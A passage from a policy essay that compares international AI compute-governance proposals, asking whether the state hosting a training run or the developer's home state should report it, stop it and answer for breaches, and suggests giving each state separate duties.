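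It also counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, while large training runs now mostly use shorter ones. A developer could therefore argue that few of its run's operations count. The MIRI draft avoids this by converting operations to a 16-bit standard or counting them all, whichever gives the higher total.

### Telling the operator's breach from the customer's

Baker and colleagues examine how states could check compliance with an AI agreement, but do not draft one. They want commitments from every state that hosts large amounts of compute, including those with no advanced developers. A host outside the agreement could misuse the chips itself or rent them to a company from a member state. That company could then do forbidden training abroad while showing no violations at home.

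To prevent this, they suggest that members use export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in cooperative countries. Members could also pressure a reluctant host with sanctions or by withholding the benefits of AI. These measures work better before the chips arrive. Malaysia already has large data centres, so members would have to persuade it to join or wait for its chips to become obsolete.

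Under their framework, organisations that own large amounts of compute would declare it, and organisations that use it would declare what they did with it. For the sample developer's run, the American cloud company would declare the cluster and the developer would declare the training. Inspectors could then compare the two declarations. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if a single entity controls them, so an operator could not avoid declaring a large cluster by spreading it across countries.

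A mismatch between the declarations would not show who caused it. Suppose inspectors find that the chips in Malaysia performed 5 × 10²⁵ more operations than anyone declared. The developer may have hidden part of its run from the cloud company, or hidden it with the cloud company's help. The cloud company may also have secretly let another customer use the chips. A government may have ordered either company to act as it did.

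Baker and colleagues suggest using reports to tell these cases apart. A cloud company or host government should usually notice a violation before international inspectors do. If it reports the violation promptly, suspicion falls mainly on the party it reported. Failing to report the violation suggests that it was involved.

An operator's silence about a violation is stronger evidence of guilt when an honest operator could have seen the violation. Suppose, using invented percentages, that operators who are helping a customer to cheat stay silent 95 per cent of the time. Honest operators have billing records, so they might miss only 10 per cent of large undeclared runs. Silence would then be 9.5 times as likely from a guilty operator as from an honest one (0.95 ÷ 0.10). But operators cannot see whether a customer is training on forbidden biological data, so honest ones might miss 90 per cent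 of those cases. Silence would then be only slightly more likely from a guilty operator (0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06) and would be almost no evidence of guilt. This suggests that an agreement should punish an operator's silence only about things the operator had the means to observe.

A guilty operator could also report its customer once it realised that inspectors were coming. To discourage this, the agreement could set a deadline, perhaps a few days after the relevant records became available, and give no credit for later reports. With a short deadline, nervous operators would report every unusual job, and officials would have to sort through the reports.

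The same method can help identify a responsible state. If the cloud company warned Malaysia and Malaysia passed the warning on, Malaysia has done its part. If Malaysia received the warning and did nothing, other members can complain about that specific failure without having to prove that Malaysia controlled the developer, which would be very difficult. If the evidence remained unclear, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a pause or partial penalties.

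Someone would still have to combine the reports, because a customer that one provider turns away can split its work among others, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### Incorporation, headquarters and licensing by the home state

None of the four proposals assigns a developer to the state where it is incorporated or where its parent has its headquarters. The certification scheme comes closest with its "home state", but it does not define the term, which could mean either. Other proposals that Ansari reviews also focus on hardware. One would create an agreement on secure chips modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and another would combine limits on training compute with registers of chips.

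*The Frontier Act* (2026), published by the office of Representative Trahan, is a US bill rather than an international agreement. Its July text defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This definition does not depend on where the entity is headquartered, so a Singaporean company with American customers could meet it.

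One likely reason is that drafters have mainly had American and Chinese developers in mind. If a company with its headquarters in California trains its models in Texas, every test assigns it to the United States, so drafters have little need to choose one. Drafters also want to control the chips, which inspectors can count, and a company's legal nationality does not help with that.

An agreement could still require the home state to license developers. It would define the home state, for example as the one where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and require the developer to get a licence from that state before every large training run. The host would check the licence before letting the run begin. The sample developer would apply in Beijing, show its licence to the cloud company in Malaysia, and remain answerable to China after the training ended.

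### The sample developer under each proposal

The table assumes that every state with a tie to the sample developer has joined, and that the developer wants to carry out its full run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in Malaysia.

| Proposal | Who must report the run? | Who must stop it if it breaks the rules? | Who answers for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The developer, to whichever state licenses it; the cloud company, under the data centre's licence | Malaysia, through the data centre's licence; the undefined "home state", through penalties | Any state that failed to enforce its rules, by losing its certificate |
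| Scher and colleagues | Any party that discovers it | Malaysia, and probably Singapore; on a literal reading, any party that discovers it | The party that another member accuses, if the Executive Council agrees |
| Miotti | Malaysia reports the chips; any party reports a suspected violation | Every party, as far as its law extends | Not stated |
| Baker and colleagues | The cloud company declares the chips; the developer declares the run | Left to the agreement | Depends partly on who reported the violation and who stayed silent |

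Malaysia has the clearest duties in all four proposals because the chips are there. Singapore's duties depend on what "jurisdiction" or "home state" means. China has a large role in the MIRI draft because it is a member of the Executive Council, not because the developer's parent is based there. If the parent were French, China would have the same powers over the run, and France might have none.

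### If Malaysia stays outside

Suppose every other state joins and Malaysia does not. Under the certification scheme, European countries would refuse the model because the developer trained it in an uncertified state, and Malaysia would find it harder to buy chips. Both measures might eventually persuade Malaysia to join. Until then, nobody would have a duty to inspect the data centre, and the developer could sell the model in other uncertified countries.

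Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell Malaysia more AI chips, but the chips already there would remain. Whether any member must stop the run depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction". If the word covers a state's companies abroad, Singapore must order the developer to stop and the United States must deal with the cloud company. If it covers only territory, no member has a duty to stop the run.

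The draft also permits "Protective Actions" against states and companies, including those outside the agreement. Members should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. As a last resort, they could sabotage the data centre electronically or attack it. It would be reckless to leave a word undefined when it determines whether Singapore has to write to a company before anyone considers bombing a data centre in Malaysia.

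The compute cap treaty would no longer provide a report on the Malaysian chips, but its bans on possession and use would still apply in London and the European Union. Baker and colleagues' system would lack the host state's commitment, which they consider necessary. The United States could still order the American cloud company to file its declarations, but inspectors would have no right to enter the site and check them.

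### If the parent moves

Now suppose that Malaysia joins, but the developer's parent moves its headquarters from Beijing to Dubai and the United Arab Emirates stays outside. Malaysia still has the same duties for the data centre, which are to declare the chips, admit inspectors and stop an illegal run. The MIRI draft lets companies from non-member states rent chips in member states, as long as the technical body monitors the use.

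The problem arises after training, when the developer can send the finished model, its test results and its release plans to Dubai within the hour. Malaysia can refuse to rent it any more chips but cannot make the parent hand over those records. Singapore could question its own company, but the parent might already have transferred the model to a different subsidiary.

The certification scheme might make this arrangement attractive. Under its narrower import rule, the model would qualify for sale in Europe because the developer trained it in Malaysia, a certified state, even though the people in charge of the model would be in a state that had accepted none of the agreement's duties. The broader supply-chain rule might keep the model out if officials counted the parent as part of the chain.

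### The case for location and the case for control

Supporters of a location rule can point out that until chips have working built-in monitoring and security features, inspectors need access to the site, which only the host state can lawfully grant. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for supervising AI hardware and finds that those a treaty would most need, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. The review's estimates imply that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, or about five and a half to eight years in all. Scher and colleagues hope that adding security features to existing chips would take only a year or two once states were tracking those chips.

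A supporter of incorporation or control can reply that a training run is a short part of a model's life. The responsible state also has to judge the developer's plans beforehand and deal with theft, accidents and misuse for years afterwards. By then the developer may be renting chips in another country, and Malaysia would be answering for a model that it could not examine and that nobody in Malaysia was using.

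Sites may also become harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, a run that once needed 10,000 chips would need 1,000. The developer's managers and head office would still be as hard to hide. To prevent such advances in methods, MIRI's draft would ban the research behind them, but a research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips.

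The best reply in favour of location is that a home state may know very little about what its company does. Singapore could license the sample developer based entirely on the developer's own documents, while the logs that contradicted them were in Malaysia. Everyone can also check where a data centre is, whereas a company can change its registration in days, and governments may disagree about whether a developer has really changed its home, as the Manus case showed.

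Supporters of control can avoid part of this problem by ignoring registration and using the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters at the start of each run. Although a data centre cannot move, its tenant can switch to another one with much less upheaval than moving a headquarters would cause.

The state hosting the compute has the better case for inspecting and stopping a training run, since other states would have to ask it for help anyway. For what happens before and after training, when the important decisions and records are with the developer, the state that controls the developer has the better case. That case is weaker if the state has no independent inspectors or treats the developer as a national champion. China might be reluctant to punish a company it was counting on to compete with American ones, and the United States might be just as protective of its own.

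### Using both

An agreement could give the host and the home state separate duties. The host would declare the cluster, admit inspectors and stop a training run when the international body asked. The home state would license the developer, obtain its records, assess its models and answer for them after training. The host would refuse any large run without a licence, and the home state would not issue one for a site that inspectors could not enter.

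If each state had its own duties, neither could wait for the other to act. A complaint would go to Malaysia if the sample developer hid chips from inspectors, and to China if it skipped its safety tests. If the developer trained in four countries, each host would answer for its own site, and China would have to add up the training at all four sites before granting the licence.

Using two connecting factors also gives some protection when one state does not join the agreement. If Malaysia did not join, China could not license a run there. If the parent company moved to Dubai, Malaysia would have to refuse the developer unless another member, such as Singapore, accepted the home state's duties in writing. This rule would also help if China and Singapore each claimed that the other was the home state, because the developer could not start until one of them had signed.

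The arrangement would add paperwork mainly for companies that train abroad. A developer that trained in its own country would deal with one government, as it would under either rule alone. Companies could therefore reduce the extra paperwork by training at home, but hosts such as Malaysia might object to losing customers to the United States and China. The agreement would also need a penalty for hosts that let a large training run start without a licence.

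If the host state and the parent company's state both stayed outside the agreement, neither duty would apply. Members could withhold chips, refuse to buy the model, and forbid their own companies and researchers to help. A developer that already had enough chips, employed its own engineers and did not want foreign customers could ignore all these measures.
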